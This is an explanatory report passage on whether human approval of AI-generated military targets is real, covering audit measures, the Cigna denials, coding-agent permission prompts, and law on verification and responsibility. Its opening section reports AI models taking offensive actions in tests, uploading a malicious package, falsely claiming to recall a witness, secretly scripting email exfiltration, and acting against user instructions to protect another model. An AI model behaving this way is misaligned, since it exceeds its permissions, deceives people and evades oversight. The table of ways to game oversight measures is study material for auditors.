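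Anthropic found similar incidents in its own tests, the earliest from April. Claude Mythos 5, for example, uploaded a malicious package to a public repository of Python software. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* attributes the incidents to a misconfiguration. The models were told that they had no internet access when they did. That explains how a test reached real companies but doesn't fully explain the models' behaviour. When Anthropic edited the transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, although it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm.

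Later disclosures were more varied. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that an older Claude model sent a police department a tip about a homicide and claimed to recall seeing someone who matched a description. Anthropic said that the cases in that report had minimal real-world impact. In November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them. OpenAI suspected that this was a side effect of training but was not certain.

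In *The ‘War Games’ Problem* (Homeland Security News Wire, 2026), a law and ethics scholar objects to calling any of this "going rogue", arguing that developers who do not specify what software may do should not be surprised when it tries every option for reaching its goal. This fits the Hugging Face case well, but it fits less well with case studies in which Anthropic describes models acting on their own motivations against a user's instructions, such as protecting another model or steering a human coworker. Those behaviours are closer to the behaviour the planning argument depends on, but they do not establish that a model would pursue one aim across thousands of separate plans.

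In August Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cyber incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026).

### Evidence from military use

There appears to be no public evidence that a military planning system has pursued aims of its own. The 2026 incidents, including those that reached government websites, occurred in tests, internal work and other non-military use.

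The closest military case was a false report about a Chinese ship. In spring 2026, during the Iran war, an analyst at an American special operations command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, which circulated widely. The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete’s AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*, citing a CNN investigation based on four unnamed sources, says that troops were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials checked the report more closely. 444's *Az amerikai hadsereg majdnem háborúba keveredett Kínával* (2026), a Hungarian account of the same investigation, adds that officials made this check only just before the planned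 operation.

Neither account suggests that the chatbot favoured a confrontation. It made a mistake, the standard format hid how it had reached its answer, and a late human check caught the error.

Human policy and ordinary error are also enough to explain the known wartime failures, without assuming that the planning system had a hidden aim. In Gaza, by the officers' account, commanders set the loose rules that staff followed. In Minab, the database entry was wrong years before Maven included language models.

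The lack of evidence would be more reassuring if outsiders could examine military systems. AI companies have been slow to find problems even in their own records. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated two of its incidents critical but did not discover or disclose them until months later. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times in one evaluation, and that the company noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted a review.

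Anthropic's February assessment also assumed that no major government relied on Claude in a way that let it heavily influence high-stakes decisions. The Iran war began at the end of that month, and American forces reportedly used tools such as Claude to flag possible targets. Whether that counts as heavy influence depends on how much the approvers changed the tools' output, which is not public.

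## How to tell whether an approval is real

An approval rate alone does not show whether the approvers would stop a bad plan.

Suppose a month's 1,000 plans include 20 faulty ones. One officer studies every plan and refuses 39, 10 faulty and 29 sound. Another officer refuses 39 at random without reading any. Both approve 96.1 per cent of the plans, but the second officer catches only 0.78 faulty plans on average and has a 45 per cent chance of catching none.

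Both officers changed the outcome 39 times, so counting changes doesn't show which officer's approval was real. An auditor has to identify the faulty plans and count how many of those each officer stopped. The officer who read the plans stopped half of the faulty ones, while refusing at random stops about 4 per cent of them. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) also warns that a high rate of corrections does not necessarily mean good oversight, and recommends reviewing individual cases alongside the numbers.

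### Six measures and how to game them

An auditor can judge much better whether an approval is real by using several measures at once. Each is easy to game on its own, but gaming all of them takes about as much effort as reviewing the plans.

| Measure | How to calculate it | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Review time against reading time | Time the plan was open ÷ time needed to read it | Leave plans open while doing other work |
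| Correct and mistaken overrides | Share of faulty plans refused; share of sound plans refused | Define "faulty" so narrowly that few plans qualify |
| Detection of planted errors | Planted errors caught ÷ planted errors shown | Plant easy errors, or warn colleagues about them |
| Evidence opened before approval | Share of approvals in which the officer opened the source material | Open every file without reading it |
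| Outcomes of refusals | Share of refused plans that staff dropped, corrected or resubmitted unchanged | Refuse a plan, then approve a near copy |
| Dependence on the reviewer | Faulty plans that only this reviewer stops ÷ all faulty plans | Remove other checks, or send the reviewer bad drafts to catch |

How much the outcome depends on the approver is the measure closest to the definition of nominal approval, and the hardest to obtain. A headquarters cannot let faulty strikes go ahead to see what would have happened without the approver. It can compare outcomes with and without the approver in exercises, or estimate the difference from planted errors and what other checks catch. Neither method captures the approver's influence on drafts.

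Review time is easy to record but hard to interpret. An officer who approves a 1,200-word plan after 20 seconds has not read it, though a briefing may have covered it. Longer reviews are not always better. *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026) tested people who checked AI-generated adverts. In reviews that took at least 4.1 minutes and had no automatic warnings, people marked the product as wrong in only 35 per cent of scenes, compared with 65 per cent in the majority verdict on the same adverts. The comparison was exploratory, and the people behind the majority verdict had seen the warnings, so they may have marked some scenes only because the software had flagged them.

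Short reviews can also be good. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked court cases in which the defendant had not responded. Those with an AI assistant were more accurate and worked 24 to 34 per cent faster. An auditor therefore needs to know what the approver's tools do before calling a review too short.

Opening the evidence is a better sign of real review. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) planted wrong figures in financial drafts and let an AI reviewer look up lines in the original statements. With one look-up the reviewer caught a third of the errors, and with nine it caught them all. A tired officer might use the evidence they open less reliably than the AI did.

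### Insurance denials at Cigna

The American insurer Cigna is a well-documented civilian example of very fast sign-off. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described a Cigna system called PxDx, which compares each patient's diagnosis with a list of accepted tests and treatments and flags mismatches. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds. Former employees said Cigna's doctors signed refusals of the flagged claims in batches without opening the patients' files.

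Internal records showed more than 300,000 refusals in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, or about 100 hours of work for all the doctors combined. One doctor refused 121,000 claims. Cigna sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases, but ProPublica does not mention a similar score for accuracy.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said the system was designed to speed up payment for routine screenings. It also denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. Customers have since sued over the system, according to The Hospitalist.

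If the records are right, the doctors had no time to read anything. We can't infer from this how many refusals were wrong, since a simple comparison of codes may often be correct. Appeals give only a rough idea. Cigna expected 5 per cent of patients to appeal, and ProPublica reports a congressional letter saying that about 80 per cent of appealed refusals in a different process, prior authorisation, were overturned. If the same share applied to PxDx, 1,000 refusals would lead to 50 appeals and 40 reversals. The number of wrong refusals could then be as low as 40, if the patients who didn't appeal had no valid case, or about 800, if their cases were as good as those of the patients who did. An audit that examines only disputed decisions likewise can't show how many of the undisputed ones were wrong.

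The comparison with targeting is limited because PxDx doctors approved recommendations to refuse payment, usually of a few hundred dollars, for care the patient had already received. A patient can appeal a wrong refusal, but deaths from a wrongly approved strike are irreversible.

### Permission prompts for coding agents

Software developers make similar decisions when they use AI coding agents. In its manual setting, Anthropic's Claude Code asks permission before it runs commands on a user's computer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of these requests. An earlier Anthropic figure was 93 per cent, according to Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*. Anthropic takes the high rate as a sign that many users click without reading, a habit that its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue.

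The approval rate alone cannot show whether approvals are real, because most commands are probably harmless. Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presented for approval. They may have read the plans more carefully than the commands, but they may also have rejected many safe plans because they wanted something different.

The approval rate also leaves out anything users approved in advance. Nearly half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without case-by-case approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. A headquarters that pre-approves a category of targets also removes those targets from its approval rate.

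Anthropic's experiment with planted errors is more informative. Each of 1,053 paid testers saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests, and 143 of them (13.6 per cent) refused it. An automatic checker blocked 937 of the same commands, including all but six of the 143 that testers refused. Adding human review to the checker would therefore have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped only from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. By the dependence measure, the testers' approval was close to nominal, at least for this kind of command.

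Anthropic ran the study while promoting the automatic checker. The testers also worked in a test environment, where they had less to lose than in their own projects. An officer approving a strike has far more reason to be careful, but may find errors harder to spot than a programmer faced with an obviously destructive command.

What the screen shows also matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of coding agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request did not make clear what the command would do (some reports involved both). For example, a user might approve running a script without seeing its contents. An officer who sees only "command post" and a confidence score has a similar problem.

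### Making people think before they accept advice

A "cognitive forcing function" is a step that interrupts people and makes them think before they accept a recommendation. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them on 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI recommended a replacement, but a quarter of the time it had misidentified the ingredient. Some people saw the advice and an explanation immediately. Others saw the advice only after making their own decision, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button.

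| When the AI was wrong | Advice shown immediately | Forced reflection | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed its choice of ingredient | 64% | 48% | |
| Chose the right ingredient | 8% | 27% | 49% |

Forced reflection helped, but people with no AI still did much better on these meals. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that deciding first works better than waiting.

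Across all meals, forced reflection did not improve accuracy. A rough inference from the averages is that people who had to reflect chose the right ingredient about 67 per cent of the time when the AI was right, compared with 72 per cent for the others, which cancelled out most of their gain when it was wrong. This trade-off would matter more with a better tool. If the tool were wrong only 2 per cent of the time, the same changes would add about 0.4 percentage points to overall accuracy when it was wrong and subtract about 5 when it was right. A headquarters might still accept that loss if missed errors killed people and wrongly refused plans only caused delay.

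Participants rated the forced designs as more complex, but no more mentally demanding. People who enjoy hard thinking benefited more on the full task. A 30-second wait for each of 1,000 plans adds more than eight hours.

In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to the approval of a plan. They gave 214 people AI-written plans for five writing tasks. Three of the plans had a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps. Before making a final judgement, one group had to name an assumption behind a step, a second had to say what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed".

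People who named assumptions accepted faulty plans less often than those who answered the "what if" question, but neither group differed reliably from those who only clicked. Reported workload was about the same in every group. Users found the "what if" question more helpful, although it led to worse results. Asking officers which safeguard they prefer may therefore be a poor way to choose one.

Even the benefit of naming assumptions is uncertain. Ghosh and colleagues report that participants who named assumptions were more likely to judge plans correctly than those who just clicked, but this result reversed after adjusting for differences between participants. The adjustment also reversed which tasks were easier, so a coding error is possible.

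*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends requiring written reasons for agreement as well as disagreement. This seems sensible, because an officer who must explain only refusals has an extra reason to approve. Neither experiment tested this requirement. Officers could also paste in the same sentence each time or have a language model write one. Auditors could look for repeated wording and ask officers to explain a sample of their approvals in person.

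### Planted errors as a remedy

Planted errors can improve detection as well as measure it. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, 102 students searched for a letter T that appeared in 10 per cent of pictures. They found more of the Ts when the researchers added 50 practice pictures with feedback to each 250 real ones, and false alarms stayed rare. The students took about 8 per cent longer to decide that a picture had no T, besides the time spent on the extra pictures.

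The benefit was mostly limited to targets that resembled the planted ones, so a headquarters that plants only ammunition errors should not expect officers to get better at spotting clinics.

Airports already do this at scale. Many countries require software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags, and European screeners who miss too many must retrain. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, studied an airport where screeners caught 88 per cent of the inserted items. But 51 screeners rated a sample of the images and judged 34 per cent to be badly placed or to show an unrealistic scene, such as a gun on top of a small purse. Screeners may therefore learn to spot the fakes instead of the weapons. Even if they caught every unrealistic image, they must have caught about 82 per cent of the others,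 so the test was still useful.

A planted target is more dangerous than a planted picture of a gun because a system error could lead to a real strike. The software must block the planted target from leaving the headquarters, even if every officer approves it. Anthropic took a similar precaution by changing only the text that testers saw, so the dangerous command never ran even when they approved it.

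### Separate reviewers, risk tiers and caps

Adding a second reviewer may not help. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reviews experiments with conflicting results on whether having two people search makes rare items less likely to be missed. The reviewers' independence probably matters more than their number. When one Cigna patient appealed the refusal of a $350 blood test, a different Cigna doctor upheld the refusal. A doctor outside the company then judged the test medically necessary, and Cigna paid. This is only one case, but it shows why an auditor should ask who employs the second reviewer and what evidence that person sees.

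Oversight can also be divided among separate teams. *Keeping an Eye on AI* gives a hiring example in which some people judge individual applicants, one team looks for patterns across the system, and another checks that the system follows the rules. Both teams can stop the software. In a headquarters, a team that watches the whole system could notice that one flaw had spoiled hundreds of plans. It would need extra staff, and its authority to stop the software would mean little if nobody were allowed to use it during an operation.

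Software can serve as the extra reviewer. The War on the Rocks commentary proposes using AI as a red team that continuously challenges target recommendations on legal, ethical and strategic grounds. Anthropic's checker performed strongly, which makes this plausible for dangers that developers can describe in advance. But warnings take time to read. In the advert study, the median review took 4.1 minutes with automatic findings and 2.9 minutes without them.

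Software or staff can sort proposals into risk tiers so that people spend their time on the dangerous ones. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveyed ways of handling approvals for AI agents and found that this kind of screening was the only one claimed to offer both high security and few interruptions. No commercial product in the survey used it. Anthropic's auto mode, which became the default for many users in August 2026, works similarly, though Anthropic still recommends human review of high-stakes changes.

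A tiered system can assign a case to the wrong tier. A program that relied on the old database entry for the school in Minab, for example, might have given the school the lightest review. Auditors should also check a random sample from the lowest tier.

A cap would limit how many decisions one officer makes in a shift. Anthropic's testers caught about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. A cap might prevent some of that decline, although testers who clicked fastest may have been both more careless and more likely to reach 50 requests. Staff could evade a cap by combining ten targets in one proposal, so it should count targets rather than proposals.

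### An audit of one headquarters

Suppose officers at a headquarters approved 2,910 of 3,000 AI-generated target nominations in a month, or 97 per cent, with one approver on duty at all times. Inspectors examine the computer logs and, without warning the officers, add 60 nominations with planted errors, counted separately from the 3,000. Independent analysts then use their own sources to check all 90 refusals and 200 randomly chosen approvals.

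| Measure | What the inspectors find | What would suggest real review |
|---|---|---|
| Review time | Half took under 35 seconds; the summary takes 150 seconds to read | Most reviews long enough to read the summary |
| Evidence opened | Newest photograph opened in 6% of approvals | Opened in nearly all approvals |
| Planted errors visible in the summary | 15 of 20 caught | 15 or more caught |
| Planted errors visible only in a photograph | 1 of 20 caught | 15 or more caught |
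| Planted errors contradicted by a recent outside message | 0 of 20 caught | At least half caught |
| Reasons for refusal | 82 over the casualty ceiling, 8 from doubts about the target | More refusals based on doubts that proved correct |
| After the 8 doubtful targets | 5 returned unchanged, and the next shift approved them | Staff dropped them or found new evidence |

The officers caught 16 of the 60 planted errors, or 27 per cent. Most importantly, they caught 15 of the 20 in the summary but only one of the 40 that required them to look elsewhere. Forty tests is a small sample, but their true detection rate for errors outside the summary is probably below 14 per cent.

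The analysts find that six of the 200 approved targets were wrong. That suggests about 87 among all 2,910, although the true number could plausibly be from 32 to 187. Three of the eight targets that officers doubted were also wrong. The next shift approved five of the eight, including two of the wrong ones. The officers' doubts therefore stopped one wrong target out of about 90, along with two sound ones. A simple program could have made the other 82 refusals by applying the casualty ceiling.

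Together, these results show nominal approval. Neither the short reviews nor the 97 per cent would show it alone. Officers might have reviewed the nominations quickly because they had attended a thorough briefing, but such a briefing should have helped them catch more of the hidden errors. The inspectors also find that staff do not prepare better nominations for stricter officers, so the approvers do not appear to be improving the drafts indirectly.

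To find the cause, the inspectors give the same officers a quiet day and 40 new nominations, half of which have errors visible only in a photograph. If the officers catch 16 of the 20 errors, they have the skill and information they need. They may also have enough time in normal work, because 3,000 ten-minute reviews take 500 hours and the post is staffed for 720 hours a month. The inspectors should check whether other duties fill those hours, or whether the review procedure covers only the casualty ceiling. If the officers catch only three errors, they need training in reading photographs or help from someone trained to read them. If they notice the errors but approve the targets anyway, the inspectors should find out what happened to the last officer who refused one.

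## Law and responsibility when approval is nominal

An audit showing that a headquarters approves targets without really reviewing them does not settle whether anyone has broken the law. No treaty in force sets a minimum review time or requires a person to approve each target. The nearest rule, Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires attackers to check their targets. A signature on an approval is at most evidence that someone checked the target.

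### The duty to verify

Under Article 57, "those who plan or decide upon an attack" must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military (IIHL, 2021). Attackers' other duties under the article include taking constant care to spare civilians, choosing weapons and methods that limit civilian harm, holding back if the expected harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and calling off an attack if the target turns out to be civilian.

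The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified the protocol, but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regards these duties as customary law, which binds every state. American and Israeli forces accept that they must take feasible precautions.

The article covers planners as well as the person who decides, so they can divide the work. If analysts have studied a radar station for months and a satellite photographed it this morning, an approver who spends one minute on the new photograph has probably done enough. One minute is not enough for the warehouse with a nine-week-old photograph, however many people have signed its folder. A brief check can satisfy the duty if the approver knows what earlier reviewers examined and when, and looks for anything that may have changed since.

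Dorsey and Bo (2025) point out in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* that lawyers have paid less attention to software that recommends targets than to autonomous weapons. They reject the common view that such software needs little regulation because it only assists a human. If a program identifies a building, ranks it and estimates how many people a strike would kill, it has done much of what Article 57 requires.

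In *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026), Dorsey argues that heavy reliance on computer models could make civilian harm seem normal and displace the judgement needed to weigh it. A model can estimate that a strike will kill six civilians, but someone still has to decide whether destroying the target justifies those deaths.

Article 57 requires a force to do "everything feasible" to verify its targets. Some military lawyers think this does not require human judgement at all, and that a program could satisfy the duty by itself if it verified targets better than any officer. But if the program misses some errors that an available officer with a recent photograph would catch, the force has not done everything feasible until the officer has checked.

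### When the shortage of time was chosen

A 1980 protocol on incendiary weapons defines feasible precautions as those that are "practicable or practically possible" in the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations, so a precaution that is physically possible may still not be feasible.

On a narrow reading, the circumstances that determine the legal duty are those the approver faces when the proposal arrives. An officer with 20 seconds to decide would have to do only what is possible in 20 seconds. A headquarters could then reduce its legal duty by sending the officer more targets, leaving less time for each.

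A broader reading also covers why the officer had only 20 seconds. Take the earlier example of 1,000 targets in a day, 900 of which analysts could have vetted in peacetime. If the force leaves every review to that day, three reviewers always on duty have about four minutes for each target. If they had vetted the 900 beforehand, which takes just over two days, they could have spent one minute rechecking each of those and 34 minutes on each of the other 100. If the attacker chose the date, it could have avoided the shortage of review time by having those 900 targets vetted first.

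The broader reading fits the text better, because Article 57 binds planners too and requires constant care throughout military operations. It also has some support from a committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the UN war crimes tribunal, which wrote in 2000 that commanders must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating intelligence about targets. That duty seems to rule out overloading the system.

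This reading has limits, because the law does not set a minimum number of analysts and a force under attack does not choose its deadline. Waiting can also get a commander's own soldiers killed or let a launcher fire on a city. No court appears to have convicted a commander for setting a pace that left no time for verification. If an overwhelming opening attack left less time to finalise targets, as the leaked findings about Minab indicate, the Minab strike would be a strong test of the broader reading.

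### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, last revised in 2023, is the main American policy on autonomous weapons. It requires commanders and operators to be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The directive does not specify how long an operator should take or what evidence the operator should see.

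The directive applies to weapon systems, including those it calls semi-autonomous because they point out or rank possible targets and leave the selection to an operator. A separate headquarters program that only recommends targets is not obviously a weapon system, even if its output goes straight to a pilot. Tan (2026) observes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

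The definitions also make nominal approval legally useful. Most autonomous weapons need a special review by senior officials before the Pentagon develops and fields them, but semi-autonomous ones do not. A developer can therefore avoid the senior review by adding a step in which an operator selects each target. It is harder to check whether the operator really chooses than whether the step exists.

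In April 2026, the Pentagon approved a new edition of its targeting manual without announcing it. Bloomberg reviewed the manual, and its report appears in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The manual describes current systems as ones in which a human initiates actions, and predicts a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also suggests that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems. A strike that needs approval should not go ahead if the approver does nothing, but a person who only monitors has to notice a problem and intervene to stop one.

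The manual warns that relying on AI poses serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not provide them. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days. The deadline passed on 3 September, and no update appears to have become public by late November. The memorandum makes commanders accountable for protecting free speech, privacy and civil liberties when they use AI, but has no equivalent passage on wrongful strikes. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, a definition that does not require anyone to approve an action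 beforehand.

Observers disagree about the direction of the change. The law firm Crowell & Moring warns clients in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) that the update could radically change the American approach to AI-enabled warfare. In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026), Klare sees the memorandum and an earlier order on AI security as signs of greater caution.

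### Contract limits and the Anthropic dispute

AI companies can also set limits through their contracts. In his AI strategy of January 2026, Hegseth told the Pentagon to require "any lawful use" terms from its AI suppliers and to treat slow adoption as a greater risk than imperfect alignment. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply-chain risk.

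Neither Anthropic's position nor the Pentagon's would have guaranteed careful review. Anthropic's weapons restriction applied only when no human took part in the decision to attack, so an officer who approved every target after 20 seconds could have satisfied it. The Pentagon's terms refer to the law, which also sets no required review time.

Trump's June memorandum reduces suppliers' influence further. It orders agencies to make sure no company can disable or restrict an AI system that American forces depend on, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. It names no company. The government's concern is reasonable, since a supplier that could switch off a targeting system in wartime would have power over military operations that no voter gave it. But the memorandum leaves the military and Congress to enforce human review.

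### The Senate's draft law

In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. According to the Arms Control Association, operators would need to be able to supervise any system the bill covers, stop it and take manual control. The system would have to give them adequate monitoring data and keep records of the data and logic behind each target selection. The Pentagon would also have to keep a record of failures and near misses.

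Target-selection records would greatly help auditors, who could compare the information the software had with what the approver saw. The draft would still allow an approver to look at none of that information.

The committee also wants commanders and operators to have "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision meant to keep humans in authority over lethal decisions (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). Responsibility does not guarantee authority, though, because Congress could make an officer answer for every strike without giving that officer time to assess any of them.

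The bill was not yet law in mid-November. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) describes the bill's future as uncertain after the Democrats' midterm victory.

### The UN weapons talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. The talks cover weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Software that recommends a target to a human approver therefore falls largely outside the talks.

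Some of the draft language would still have mattered for nominal approval. In 2025, the experts' draft asked states to reduce automation bias among the weapons' users. A later draft required a human to verify targets identified by AI before a strike. At talks in September 2026, the United States and Russia got that requirement removed, along with requirements that the systems behave predictably and reliably. Glavcom's *ШІ отримує більше свободи*, a Ukrainian summary of a Washington Post investigation, says this took about 15 hours on the last day, in a session closed to civil society observers. Each of the two delegations reportedly had about ten lawyers and proposed changes faster than smaller delegations could respond. The Post relied on three sources familiar with the meetings.

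UNN's headline, *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, overstates the result, because the countries weakened a proposal, not an existing rule. The requirement deleted from the proposal might have achieved little anyway, since a state could have claimed that a glance at the screen counted as verification.

The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November. Around 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Decisions need consensus, so any of the 128 member states can block them. Some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate", and the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

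The experts now have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief called this a significant achievement, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a mandate to negotiate a treaty. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had called for such negotiations.

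### Who answers for a bad strike

The 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade shows how responsibility can disappear in a chain of approvals. CIA officers meant to nominate a Yugoslav arms agency as a target but got its location wrong. The databases that should have revealed the mistake still listed the embassy at its old address. One intelligence officer doubted the location and telephoned colleagues, but nobody stopped the strike, which killed three people.

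The committee that reviewed the NATO campaign found that the building was clearly civilian. It still advised against blaming the aircrew, who had received the wrong target, or prosecuting senior leaders, who had received wrong information from another agency. The CIA later dismissed one officer and reprimanded six. The United States paid $4.5 million for the deaths and injuries and agreed to pay $28 million for the damage to the building.

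The officer who signed off on an AI-generated target is the first candidate for blame. Careless approval is rarely a war crime, because the crime of attacking civilians requires intent. In the case of the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the Yugoslavia tribunal accepted recklessness as sufficient, but not negligence. Armed forces can still discipline officers for carelessness that isn't a crime.

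Software with a known error rate makes recklessness harder to judge. Suppose an officer knows that one name in ten is wrong and approves 60 names unread. The chance that all 60 are right is less than one in 500, so the officer can be almost certain that at least one approved target is the wrong person. Yet each individual name is probably right, so a court that examined each strike separately could miss how reckless it was to approve all 60 unread.

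The next person who might be responsible is the commander who set the pace of approvals or the category of targets. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders are guilty of their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known of them and did not take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The doctrine fits poorly here because an officer who signed by honest mistake may have committed no crime, and software is not a subordinate in law. It is more direct to treat the commander as someone who planned or decided upon the attack, as a general does by setting the score cut-off and the ceiling on civilian deaths for a whole category of targets.

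Developers are further removed from the decision to strike. A company that knowingly hid a fault would deserve much of the blame, but American law partly protects military suppliers from lawsuits over designs that the government approved. An appeals court limited that protection in *Trevino v. General Dynamics* (1989), after five Navy divers died in a diving chamber whose design their families blamed. It held that a government signature on the contractor's drawings does not protect the contractor if officials merely rubber-stamped them. Foreign victims of a wartime strike would face many other obstacles in an American court.

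In principle, the state is the easiest party to hold responsible, because it is legally responsible for the acts of its armed forces and a victim need not prove which officer was at fault. In practice, few courts can make a powerful state pay compensation. Any compensation would also come from the treasury, so the commander who set the pace of approvals would have little reason to slow down.

### The moral crumple zone

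In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a person in an automated system can absorb blame much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. When the system fails, the nearest human takes the blame despite having had little control, and this protects the system and the organisation behind it.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. Elish objects that accounts of the crash focused on the pilots' mistakes, although automation had left them with little practice flying by hand and then returned control to them in a crisis.

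An officer who has 20 seconds per target and orders to accept the software's choice is in a similar position. A log with that officer's name on it lets everyone else say that a human made the decision. This is unfair to the officer and leaves the cause in place, because the next officer will have the same time limit and orders.

One argument for holding the officer responsible is that the officer could have refused to sign. Other people rely on the signature, and the officer knows that no review took place. Unlike a pilot in a stall, who has to keep flying the aircraft, an approver can usually decline. On this view, officers should have a duty to refuse whenever proper review is impossible, and an officer who signs anyway has made a false statement, regardless of who caused the shortage of time.

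An officer can be held responsible for approving a target only if refusing was a realistic option. When Britain ratified Additional Protocol I, it declared that the duty to call off an attack applies only to people with "the authority and practical possibility" to do so. A major may have the formal authority but expect to lose the post for using it. If the major refuses and the next shift approves the same targets, the refusal ends the major's career without saving anyone.

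Organisations can also make refusal harder without forbidding it. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that in September 2026 Hegseth ordered every rejected request to use counter-drone equipment to carry a signed explanation and go to a central task force. The order covers equipment, where delay can leave troops exposed to drones, not target approval. A similar rule for targets would push tired officers towards approving them.

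A financial auditor who cannot get enough evidence can issue a "disclaimer of opinion", a formal statement that the audit supports no conclusion about the accounts. A targeting system could similarly let officers mark a proposal "not reviewed", instead of approving or rejecting it, and send it to the commander who set the pace of review. That commander could then provide more time, drop the target, or approve it personally after being told in writing that nobody had checked it. An officer who used this option would have met the duty to refuse, and the commander could not claim to have been unaware that the proposal was unchecked.
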